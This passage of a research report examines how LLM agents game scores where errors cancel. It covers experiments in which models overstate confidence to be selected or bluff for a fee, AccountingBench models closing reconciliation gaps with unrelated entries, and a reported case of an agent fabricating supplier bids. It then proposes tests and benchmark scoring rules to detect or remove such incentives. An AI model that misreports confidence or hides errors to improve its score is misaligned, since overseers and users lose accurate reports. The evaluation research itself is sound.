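This reward is also flawed because it is not proper, as Tan and colleagues point out. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, cannot tell which of its answers are right, and faces a target that weights the two numbers equally. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Stating 70% leaves an average gap of 0.21 from the target, while stating 85% reduces it to 0.15, so the model should exaggerate its confidence whatever its record.

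### Claiming more confidence to get the work

In these training experiments, it is hard to tell what the model knew when it gave a wrong answer. Experiments with stated payoffs can make this clearer, because researchers ask a model for the same information with and without a reason to distort it.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six language models that each contribute search results for a question. A coordinator passes on only the two contributions from the models that report the most confidence. The experimenters held each model's contribution and initial confidence fixed, then asked the model to report its confidence again under different payoffs. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two sizes of Qwen 3 on 200 questions.

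When the payoff was for being selected, the average report was 0.218 higher than under neutral instructions. Of the models that could cross the selection cutoff, 95.8% did. Adding a Brier penalty reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

A small exaggeration lowers the score very little, as with the reports used to gain permission to act in Lovén and Tarkoma's model. If an AI model's confidence is 0.05 below the cutoff, overstating it by 0.05 lowers the expected score by only 0.0025 times the Brier score's weight.

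In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that returned the expected payoff of every report they could make, without pointing out the best one. Under the Brier penalty, 75.3% of the models crossed the cutoff. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some models had been reporting more honestly only because they had not worked out which report had the highest expected payoff. When the payoff rule deducted the value of being selected, the share fell to 2.1%.

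The experiment treats a model's initial confidence as its belief, which is a rough measure. Even under neutral instructions, the second report differed from the first by 0.185 on average. The comparison between payoffs is more reliable than any single report because this noise is present in every condition.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, avoided the problem by telling a language model its true chance of success. In their game, a user either pays an agent to do a task or does it herself. The agent reports high or low confidence and is paid a fee if she delegates, even if it fails. The user learns how well the agent performs only when she delegates, and a failure can make her less willing to delegate in the next round.

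The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain the 56%. The model also estimated its payoff from each report, and when the estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time. This is good evidence that a model will knowingly give a false report for a higher payoff.

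The model also bluffed more often when the user already thought it honest and capable, so it could give different reports on tasks with the same chance of success. It bluffed more when the current fee counted for more than the next one.

This resembles a history-dependent incentive, but a good reputation makes a false report more attractive, rather than an earlier error as in offsetting. The experimenters also stated the reputation in the instructions instead of letting the model earn it, and they analysed its reports in the first of two rounds. The results therefore do not show how the model would report after its own failure.

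Arghal and colleagues repeated the test with multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. When asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones without the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the share that were right fell from 86.8% to 74.0%.

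### Betting more after a loss

A gambler's balance is a running score, visible before every bet. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* gave six models 100 dollars each and access to a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Every dollar staked loses ten cents on average, so the best move is always to stop. A model that bets more after a loss is responding to its record, even though the record doesn't change the best move.

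After a single loss, models that could choose their stake raised the share of their balance they bet by 58% on average. With a fixed stake of 10 dollars, the share rose by 10%, but only because 10 dollars is a larger part of 90 dollars than of 100.

The 58% figure exaggerates the response, however, because the measure counts every decrease as zero. Suppose a model flips a coin before each bet to decide whether to stake 10% or 20% of its balance. The share it stakes doubles a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same or falls, so the measure gives an average rise of 25%, even though the model ignores its losses. The models in the experiment also raised their share after wins, by 28% on the same measure.

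A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B varied whether and how often the model could choose its stake. When the experimenters set the stake at $70, the model went bankrupt in 2% of games. The rate was 5% when it chose a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again every round.

The paper concludes that the freedom to choose again after a loss makes loss chasing possible. But this freedom also made the model play longer. With a fixed stake it usually stopped at its first loss, whereas with a new choice each round it played about 16 rounds of a game that loses money, so some of the extra bankruptcies would have happened even if it had never raised a bet. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B, bankruptcies increased much less, from 1% to 15%, and that model placed a bet in only 21 of its 100 fixed-stake games.

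Targets made the models take more risk. In a second game, models could leave or choose among three losing gambles. Asking them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and they chose the most variable gamble more often. A target works like a pass mark, so an agent that is short of it can gain by gambling. That doesn't explain why the models also raised their targets during play in about half of these games, compared with 11 to 17% of games without the instruction.

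Loss chasing means taking risks when behind, which differs from making deliberate errors to offset earlier ones. The six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Filling a quota

*Do Language Models Mix?*, by the economist Joshua Foster (2026), is a cleaner test of how models use a visible record. Foster asked six models to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability, such as one third. Each model made ten choices in a row. In one version it saw a list of its earlier choices, and in the other it didn't. The task had no opponent, prize or score.

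The instruction applies to each choice separately, and under the prompt, every decision used the same probabilities. A model that has picked the named letter three times in nine choices should still pick it with probability one third on the tenth. If it does this on every choice, its total over ten choices will vary from run to run. Three is the most likely total, but it should occur in only about 26% of runs, or 12 of 48.

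The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 picked the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. When the stated probability was one half, all 48 of Gemma's runs and 46 of Qwen's contained five of each letter, where chance would again produce about 12 such runs. These models were *quota filling*, or choosing the next output so that the counts in the record match a target share. On the tenth choice, a model filling a quota of three must pick the named letter if it has picked it twice, and must avoid it if it has picked it three times.

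Without a random-number tool, the models used the record in place of chance to vary their choices. In single choices without a record, each model had picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 cases where the probabilities were unequal. Both apparently understood the instruction, because when Foster gave them the tool, they used it to match the stated probabilities closely.

Three other models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also came close to equal shares when the probability was one half, but they did it by switching letters after most choices. At unequal probabilities they did not fill quotas, picking the less likely letter between 5 and 25 times in 960 choices when the instruction called for about 166. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning favoured the more likely letter almost as strongly. Even Gemma and Qwen picked the less likely letter only a little more than half as often as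 they should have over the full range of unequal probabilities.

Filling a quota is like compensating to keep a fixed error rate, where a surplus of misses makes the next hit more likely. An agent that treats "wrong 10% of the time" as a quota would try to make up for a shortage of errors. In Foster's experiment, two models adjusted their choices to a count without any reward for doing so. But neither letter was a worse answer than the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would give a wrong answer to fix a count.

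### Books that must balance

In bookkeeping, a model can have both a visible error and a reason to offset it. A bookkeeper compares the total in a company's books with the bank balance, and the check passes if the difference is zero. Opposite errors cancel out in this check, as they do in the demand agent's average.

Suppose a bookkeeper misses a 400-dollar rent payment, so the books show 10,000 dollars while the bank shows 9,600. Finding and recording the rent payment is a correction. Recording next month's 400-dollar software bill instead is an offsetting error. It also brings the books to 9,600, but the rent is still missing and the software bill is in the wrong month. When the company pays the software bill, the bank balance will fall by 400 dollars but the books, which already include it, won't change, so the gap will return.

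In 2025, the company Penrose reported this kind of behaviour in *AccountingBench*, a test in which language models kept a company's books. When the books did not match the bank balance, models used unrelated transactions to close the gap. This result is the closest in this section to the demand agent that reports 90 instead of 100, because the error was already in the record, the model could see its size, and a second error hid it from the check.

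The test used models that have long been outdated, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is today. The errors could also be honest mistakes. A model looking for a missing payment of 400 dollars has good reason to consider any transaction of 400 dollars, and it may pick the wrong one by mistake. The resulting entry would close the gap exactly, just as a deliberate offset would.

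## How can an evaluator tell an offsetting error from an ordinary one?

When a bookkeeping model makes a wrong entry that balances the books, the entry looks the same whether the model chose it to close the gap or made it by mistake. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to consider the other reasons one error might follow another, then find conditions in which those reasons and deliberate offsetting would lead to different results.

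### Other reasons for a second error

An agent may make more errors just because its conversation has become long. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three language models on 100-turn dialogues in which each message changed something like a budget or stock list and asked a question about it. When they could see the whole conversation, the models answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell sharply even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. In separate runs of those dialogues, models that saw a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation answered 82–86% of questions correctly from turn 21 onwards, compared with 10–14% with the full conversation.

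The summary was shorter than the conversation, left out the model's earlier replies and supplied the right figures, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped. A smaller experiment in the same paper removed only the replies. Models solved mathematics problems whose details arrived over several messages, either with or without their own earlier replies in view. In 39 cases a model succeeded in only one version, and in 34 of those it succeeded without its replies in view. All the models were old or small, and current ones may handle longer conversations before their accuracy drops.

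Errors in a model's history can also lead it to make new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often models made a new one at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward did not count as new. Larger models were still affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

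Very small models can repeat a failed command despite an explicit error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave models a choice of four commands after one of them had failed. The probability of choosing the failed command rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the increase came mainly from having the command's text in context.

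The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that independent chance events even out, so that tails is due after a run of heads. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites an experiment in which people showed this bias even though betting on the streak to continue paid more. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) tested early language models and found the bias in GPT-4 but not clearly in ChatGPT. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), most models switched sides about five times when simulating eight coin flips, compared with the 3.5 expected by chance. But *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that large models from the same period mostly gave rational answers to questions about such beliefs, so a model that can explain the fallacy may still alternate too much in its own choices.

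For forecasts of chance events, the gambler's fallacy and offsetting shift the next forecast in opposite directions. Suppose an agent forecasts a 50% chance of heads for each of ten coin flips, and seven come up heads. An agent that commits the fallacy thinks tails is now more likely, so it lowers its next forecast for heads below 50%. An agent that wants its average forecast to match the average outcome has forecast too few heads, so it raises its next forecast above 50%.

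Finally, the agent may have left the first error in place, making later results wrong too. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web or using office software. The agents fixed 725 without help, and the rest, nearly half, were still unresolved when the record ended.

### The same item after opposite records

An evaluator can distinguish most of these explanations by giving the agent the same item after each of two records that differ only in the direction of past errors. Suppose an agent approves or rejects invoices, and its operator scores it by the gap between the number it approved and the number that were valid, so that a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection cancel out.

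The evaluator prepares two versions of a log of 20 invoices, ten of them valid. In one version the agent approved five invalid invoices, and in the other it rejected five valid ones. The invoices, their order and the number of errors are the same. After each log, the evaluator shows the agent a new, clearly valid invoice. If the agent has approved five too many, rejecting this invoice reduces the gap between approved and valid invoices from five to four. If it has approved five too few, rejecting the invoice increases the gap to six. Approving a clearly invalid invoice reduces the gap only after the log with too few approvals.

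The new invoices should be ones that the agent judges correctly when it sees no log. An agent that learns it has approved five bad invoices has good reason to be stricter with doubtful ones, which would be a correction rather than an offsetting error. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pairing to study other biases, asking each question with and without a trigger and measuring how much the answer changes.

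In a second condition, the agent sees the same logs but no mention of a score. Hiding only the running total would not be enough, because the agent could work it out from the log. In a third condition, the evaluator tells the agent that it loses one point for every wrong decision, so errors add up instead of cancelling. An agent that was offsetting errors to improve its score then has no reason to continue. The third condition gives clearer evidence than the second, because an agent that is told nothing about a score may guess that opposite errors cancel.

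The table shows what each explanation predicts for wrongful rejections of clearly valid invoices.

| Explanation | Which log leads to more wrongful rejections? | Score hidden | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Too many approvals | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |
| Long conversation | Neither | No change | No change |
| Copying earlier mistakes | Too many rejections | No change | No change |
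| Gambler's fallacy about the invoices | Neither, since both logs contain the same invoices | No change | No change |
| Quota filling | Too many approvals | No change | No change |
| Becoming too strict after criticism | Too many approvals | No change | No change |
| Failure to repair | Neither, since the old errors don't affect the new invoice | No change | No change |

An evaluator who reverses the record also has to change the score, because reversal alone can't separate offsetting from two other behaviors that produce the same result. An agent that tries to approve about half of all invoices will reject more of them after a log with 15 approvals than after one with five, and so will an agent that has become too strict.

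The test can miss an agent that offsets out of habit. After long training on a netted score, the agent may continue to offset under an additive one, and its results would look like quota filling. The evaluator would then have to compare the agent with a copy trained on an additive score.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose the evaluator tests many valid invoices in this way. The agent wrongly rejects 30 of them only after the log with too many approvals, and 12 only after the log with too many rejections. Invoices on which it gave the same answer both times say nothing about the effect of the log. If the log made no difference, each of the other 42 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin flip. McNemar's test, which Şenol also used to compare the two versions of the mathematics problems, measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

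$$z=\frac{30-12}{\sqrt{30+12}}=\frac{18}{\sqrt{42}}\approx 2.8.$$

Chance alone would produce so uneven a split less than one time in a hundred.

The evaluator has to count valid and invalid invoices separately. If the agent offsets equally on both, the counts will be 30 and 12 for valid invoices and 12 and 30 for invalid ones. Combined, they are 42 and 42, which hides the effect.

The evaluator also has to compare the scoring conditions directly, because a significant result in one and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the effect differs between them. Suppose the counts under the additive score are 15 and 13, so $z$ is about 0.4, compared with 2.8 in the other condition. The difference between the counts has fallen from 18 to 2, a drop of 16. If the two conditions are independent, the standard error of that drop is about $\sqrt{42+28}$, or 8.4. The ratio of the drop to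 its standard error is 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With twice as many invoices and the same proportions, it would be 2.7.

### Logs that are too even

Evaluators often have only existing logs and cannot change the record, but they can still check whether the errors balance more evenly than chance would predict. Ten independent fair choices split five and five about 25% of the time. Four groups of ten would all do so only about four times in a thousand. If an agent's choices always split evenly, as one model's did in all 48 of Foster's runs at equal odds, they are not independent.

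If an agent makes 100 errors of equal size, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the numbers of high and low errors will typically differ by about ten. They will differ by two or less 24% of the time. The probability that five such logs will all end that close to zero by chance is less than one in a thousand. The evaluator should count errors rather than answers, because an accurate agent reviewing invoices will approve exactly half if exactly half are valid.

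An evaluator can't tell from an overly even log why the agent balanced it. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose at random among four options. The favourite option's share fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% when the models could see their earlier answers, although no score was at stake. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models that see their full history can come reasonably close to equal shares, but each choice tends to move away from the one before.

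The order of the errors can help distinguish offsetting from simple alternation. Suppose an agent's last four errors were high, high, high and low, all the same size. An alternating agent will make a high error next, while an offsetting agent will make another low one because its total is still too high, and will stop once the total reaches zero.

Quota filling is harder to rule out because it also responds to a running total, though of answers rather than errors. If an agent has approved 14 of 20 invoices and 16 were valid, it has approved two too few. An agent that offsets will then approve too many, while one that aims to approve half will reject too many. The evaluator can look for stretches of the log where offsetting and quota filling would lead to opposite errors.

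### What written reasoning adds

An evaluator can't tell from counts whether the agent knew the right answer, but can sometimes tell from its written reasoning. If the bookkeeping model wrote that the software bill belonged to next month but that it would enter the bill now to close the gap, the entry would clearly be an offsetting error.

The absence of such a sentence proves little. In the data of Duan and colleagues, agents fixed 725 errors, 172 of them without visibly recognising the error. Agents can probably offset errors without mentioning them too. The providers of the three commercial models in Foster's experiment also return only summaries of the models' reasoning, so an important sentence could be missing.

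A mention of the score isn't conclusive either, because the model may be repeating its instructions. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* sorts models' written reasoning into categories and calls one of them, the raising of goals, "close to tautological" when the prompt itself tells the model to set a target. An evaluator who describes the score to the agent should therefore expect the agent's reasoning to mention it under an additive score too.

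A model also doesn't always do what its reasoning supports. Foster read 28 replies that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 gave in a separate game. In all of them, the model correctly worked out that it should choose at random and with what probabilities, but then argued for one particular choice.

Clear reasoning can also make an unintended error look deliberate. In Şenol's long dialogues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while a measure of its replies' logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that starts from a wrong figure can reason consistently to a wrong answer without detecting the error.

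A more direct check is to give other copies of the agent the same record and ask for their best estimate when nothing depends on the answer. If the copies consistently answer 100, but the agent reports 90 when its score lets errors cancel out, this is evidence that the agent could have given a better answer, whatever its reasoning contains.

### Scoring repair and disclosure

An offsetting error leaves the original one in place, so the evaluator can also check whether the agent corrected the first error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) built a benchmark that does this. They collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in tasks such as customer service and managing personal apps, then restored the situation just after each error and let other agents continue. The benchmark measures repair but not offsetting, because its tasks have no running score in which errors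 cancel.

The benchmark checks separately whether the agent fixed the original error, left protected data unchanged and completed the task. When there is a user, a complete recovery also requires the agent to meet the user's request, follow the rules, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. The agent may tell the user before or after the repair, but never doing so counts as a failure.

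A bookkeeper who enters next month's software bill in place of the missing rent would fail on correction, even though the books balance. If the bill was protected data, the bookkeeper would also fail on protection. Telling the owner about the swap would make the books less misleading but would not correct them.

An ordinary check of task success can miss damage that an agent never repaired. In the app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the check left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. Even the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in only 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Dokme and colleagues also established that 57 of the errors could be fixed and 15 could not, and left the other 57 as unknown. An evaluator needs to know whether an error could be fixed before treating a failure to fix it as a choice.

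Agents can also disclose an error without repairing it. With a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but fixed none of the errors. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of its runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. These models had no cumulative score to protect, so silence about an error is weak evidence that an agent is trying to hide it.

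The timing of the check also matters. Duan and colleagues found that agents that recovered from an error in desktop tasks typically took two steps to do so, but some took as many as 78. In one of the environments used by Dokme and colleagues, 13 of the 84 runs that fixed the error with the help of a plan later undid the fix. An evaluator should therefore judge the final state of the books as well as the suspicious entry. For example, a bookkeeper who recorded a payment twice may correct the mistake by entering the same amount with the opposite sign.

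## How should an agent benchmark be scored?

Detecting offsetting errors requires paired records and many trials, so a benchmark designer is better off choosing a score that doesn't reward them. Most current agent benchmarks already use such a score, usually for unrelated reasons. The ones that can reward offsetting errors either divide returns by their variability or let calibration error affect the ranking.

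### Separate tasks and repeated trials

The simplest design gives an agent one task, scores the result and restores the starting state before the next task. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, reports the average success rate over its tasks by default. Because the set of tasks is fixed, each result counts separately toward the average, and the agent doesn't know what it got wrong earlier.

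The same paper introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of 12%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 18%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success and second on pass^20.

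Pass^k is not additive. If the evaluator estimates it by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, 18 successes in 20 trials score 0.12, 19 score 0.36 and 20 score 1. An agent that could see several failures in its earlier trials would therefore have little reason to try in the next one. But another failure can never raise the estimate, and agents don't see their other trials.

### One long run

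Some benchmarks score a long run by its final state. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses average final funds after a year of running a simulated startup. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the agent a simulated software company with a million dollars and grades it on its cash after 500 days.

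These agents can see much of their record. In CEO-Bench, the agent can query the company's cash ledger and keep a memory file. But final cash is the starting balance plus every daily change, so wasting a dollar lowers it whatever happened before. Past losses change the best next action by changing the task itself, because a company with little cash can't afford the same research. Unsold stock that keeps overnight has a similar effect in the demand example.

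Scoring bankruptcy as zero can still reward bad gambles. Suppose a gamble near the end of the run gains $150,000 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses $200,000. It loses $60,000 on average, so a company with a million dollars should refuse it. But a company with $50,000 would either end with $200,000 or go bankrupt and score zero, so the gamble raises its expected final cash from $50,000 to $80,000.

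Reporting a model's best run also favours risky strategies. A strategy that ends with $9 million one time in three and nothing otherwise averages $3 million, less than a certain $4 million. But its best result out of three runs averages $6.3 million. Chen and colleagues lead with each model's best run, though they also publish all three and count the bankruptcies. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Averaging over runs, as He and colleagues do, removes this advantage.

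CEO-Bench also requires the agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead each week, but uses the forecasts only for analysis. If they counted towards the score, an agent that had forecast $5 million and was heading for $5.2 million could waste $200,000 of the company's money to make the forecast come true, offsetting its earlier error with a deliberate one. A designer who wants to score forecasts should therefore ask about events that the agent can't influence.

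### Forecasting boards

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's forecasts on 330 questions about world news. The agent works through three months of news, one day at a time. It has a detailed record of its errors, because a file shows its latest forecast for every question and the right answer once a question has resolved. The main score is an average of separate proper scores, with unanswered questions counted as zero. An agent that learns in January that it was overconfident can use that to improve its forecasts for March, but it can't change its January scores by making a false forecast in March.

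*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) lets an agent carry its previous forecast and notes from one update to the next within a question. The agent doesn't learn the outcome during the run, and the score is an average of Brier scores. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also withholds outcomes from the agent.

ForecastBench, another forecasting leaderboard, ranks on a transformed score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the *Brier Index* as

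$$\bigl(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\bigr)\times 100\%.$$

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Ranking finished records by the index gives the same order as ranking them by average Brier score. But a forecaster that maximises its expected index should report probabilities more extreme than it believes, by an amount that depends on its record. With only one forecast, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so the forecaster should report 100% for an event it considers 70% likely. After 100 forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.2, it should report about 70.2% for the same event. The effect is negligible over many forecasts, but a developer who rewards a model after each forecast should use the Brier score.

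Several leaderboards report calibration without ranking on it. Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, ranks models by accuracy and lists each one's calibration error. In August 2025, three models shared second place with calibration errors of 72, 39 and 34 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives separate rankings for Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE) and the return from betting on the forecasts.

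Calibration error affects the ranking in the Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. At its launch in 2025, the index averaged six tests, one of which measured miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, so reducing that error by 30 points would improve a model's index by 5. A model that answers each question separately can't offset earlier errors, but it could lower its calibration error by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, as some models did in Tan and colleagues' training experiments.

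### Trading boards and arena ratings

Trading agents usually know their balance and holdings. Some leaderboards rank them by profit alone. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the company nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and published their profits and losses. A better return today raises the cumulative return, whatever the earlier returns were.

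The leaderboard in *When Agents Trade* (2025) also includes the Sharpe ratio, which can reward an agent, like a fund manager, for giving up part of a large gain. *StockBench* (2025) instead uses the Sortino ratio, which divides the average return by a measure of losses alone, so large gains don't count as risk.

The Sortino ratio can reward a larger loss when an agent's average return is negative. Suppose an agent has lost 1% on each of three days. Under the usual formula, its ratio is −0.89 if it loses 0.1% on the fourth day and −0.87, which is better, if it loses 3%. The larger loss increases the measured risk, and dividing a negative average by a larger number brings it closer to zero. StockBench combines the ratio with final return and *maximum drawdown*, the largest fall from a peak. The larger loss worsens both of these, so the combined rank is much less likely to reward it. But an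 agent that has already had a 20% drawdown can later fall 15% from a peak without worsening its maximum drawdown.

Chatbot Arena rates models by blind votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, according to CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of votes. A model isn't shown its rating while it answers, and losing a vote lowers that rating.

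The table orders these designs from least to most exposed.

| What determines the rank | Does the agent see its record? | Can a later error raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over separate tasks | No | No |
| Pass^k | No | No |
| Arena rating | No | No |
| Average of proper scores | Sometimes, as in FutureSim | No |
| Final cash | Yes | No, but a bad gamble can help near bankruptcy |
| Calibration error over separate questions | No | Yes, but the agent can't see when |
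| Sharpe or Sortino ratio | Usually | Yes, after some records |

### What each remedy costs

Resetting an agent between tasks removes its record of earlier errors, but it also prevents evaluators from observing long-run skills such as learning from feedback. In FutureSim, all models became more accurate as the simulation went on, partly because more news arrived. Resetting them every day would have hidden how well they used what they had learned. The reset must also clear stored files. CEO-Bench clears the agent's action history every simulated week but deliberately keeps its memory file, where an agent could record its errors.

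A designer can reset the agent between questions but let it keep its memory within each one. The agent can then follow a developing story without having a record of its performance on other questions. Tao and colleagues found that agents with persistent notes forecast about as well as agents that reread all the evidence, while using half as much input.

Hiding the score keeps the agent's memory intact but fails if the agent can work out the score. If the demand agent can see the stock level, it can infer yesterday's sales even when those figures are withheld. Web search can also reveal outcomes. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters. An agent with live search and a list of its old forecasts could work out much of its record. Hiding the results also denies an honest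 agent the feedback it needs to improve.

Per-step proper scores let the evaluator keep the record visible, but they don't measure calibration alone. Suppose half of all events happen. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 20 percentage points on every forecast, but both have a Brier score of 0.25 because the second forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones exactly makes up for its overconfidence.

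The meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition separates the two effects:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{uncertainty}+\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often events happen, and is 0.25 here. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, and resolution measures how far each group's observed frequency is from the overall frequency. The first forecaster has 0 for both, and the second has 0.04 for both. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this decomposition to compare forecasting systems. A leaderboard can rank by total score and also publish the three components.

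For quantities such as demand, scoring absolute errors instead of signed ones stops errors from cancelling but hides systematic bias. Errors of +5, +5, +5 and +5 have the same average size as +5, −5, +5 and −5, but the first set leaves a surplus of 20 units and the second leaves none. Scoring absolute errors can even create bias. If demand is 80 with probability 0.6 and 130 with probability 0.4, its average is 100, but a forecast of 80 has the smallest expected absolute error, 20 units against 24 for a forecast of 100. Squared error makes 100 the best forecast. With either measure, the evaluator can show any bias by publishing the average signed error in a separate column.

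Scoring a random subset, as Haghtalab and colleagues do for calibration, weakens the incentive to offset earlier errors but doesn't remove it. Suppose the demand agent has made three errors of +10, could forecast day four exactly, and knows that the operator will count each day with probability one half. A deliberate error of −10 on day four would lower the expected size of the total error from 15 to 11.25. If every day counted, it would lower the total from 30 to 20. A single random draw also makes the ranking depend partly on luck, which the operator can avoid by averaging over many draws.

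Reporting calibration without ranking on it removes the direct reward for manipulating it, but a badly calibrated model can still come first. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) justifies its separate ECE column by noting that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident, which matters to anyone who weighs its probabilities against costs. A separate column also stops working if developers treat it as a target, because training a model to improve the column brings back the incentive to manipulate calibration.

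Checking individual entries catches errors that don't show in the total, such as the unrelated transactions that closed the gap in AccountingBench. It also catches misconduct that doesn't involve offsetting. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids, which the balance alone could not have shown. *LiveMACE* (2026) scores trading agents on how they use tools, memory and rules as well as on returns, and the two kinds of ranking often differ.

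Such checks take work because someone has to establish what each entry should have been. Checking a random sample of entries takes less work, and the agent can't tell in advance which ones the evaluator will check. If the evaluator turns the checks into a score, that score needs to be additive too.

### Mixing calibration error with the Brier score

A designer might try to measure both accuracy and calibration by ranking on a weighted average,

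$$w\cdot\mathrm{ECE}+(1-w)\cdot\mathrm{Brier},$$

where lower is better. The Brier score penalises every false forecast, so it might seem to cancel the incentive that ECE creates. Whether it does depends on $w$.

Suppose a forecaster has said 50% many times and the events have happened too often, so that this group has a positive balance. The next event certainly won't happen. Saying 50% instead of 0% reduces the balance by 0.5, which lowers the ECE by $0.5/T$ over a record of $T$ forecasts. It raises the Brier score by $0.25/T$. The ranked score changes by

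$$\frac{-0.5\,w+0.25\,(1-w)}{T},$$

which is an improvement whenever $w$ is more than one third. The length of the record makes no difference to this threshold. The advantage lasts until the forecaster has removed the imbalance.

Suppose 54 of the 100 coin flips in the earlier record of 300 events come up heads. Eight false forecasts of 50% then reduce the ECE from 0.0133 to zero and raise the Brier score from 0.0833 to 0.09. If the ranked score weights the two equally, it improves from 0.0483 to 0.0450. If it gives ECE a weight of one quarter and the Brier score three quarters, it worsens from 0.0658 to 0.0675.

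A weight below one third is still not safe, because a forecaster can misreport uncertain events instead. Suppose the next event has probability $q$, somewhat below 50%. Saying 50% reduces the expected balance by $0.5-q$ and raises the expected Brier score by only $(0.5-q)^2/T$. The false forecast therefore pays if

$$w>\frac{0.5-q}{1.5-q}.$$

For an event with a 40% chance, this threshold is about 0.09. It falls towards zero as $q$ approaches 50%, so no positive weight removes the incentive completely. The calculation assumes that the balance is at least 0.5. It also ignores the effect on the 40% group, which can only add to the expected gain, because an honest forecast never reduces the expected size of its own group's imbalance. A small weight still limits the distortion, because only small misreports then improve the expected score.

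The mixed score may add little information. Yang and colleagues' main table covers 1,367 events and five models, from GPT-5 with a Brier score of 0.184 and an ECE of 0.042 to Llama-4-Scout with 0.219 and 0.060. Applied to these figures, the formula ranks the five models in the same order as the Brier score alone until $w$ reaches about 0.7. For these models, a weight of one half would create an incentive to misreport without changing the ranking. Other models could differ more, but a separate ECE column would also show that.

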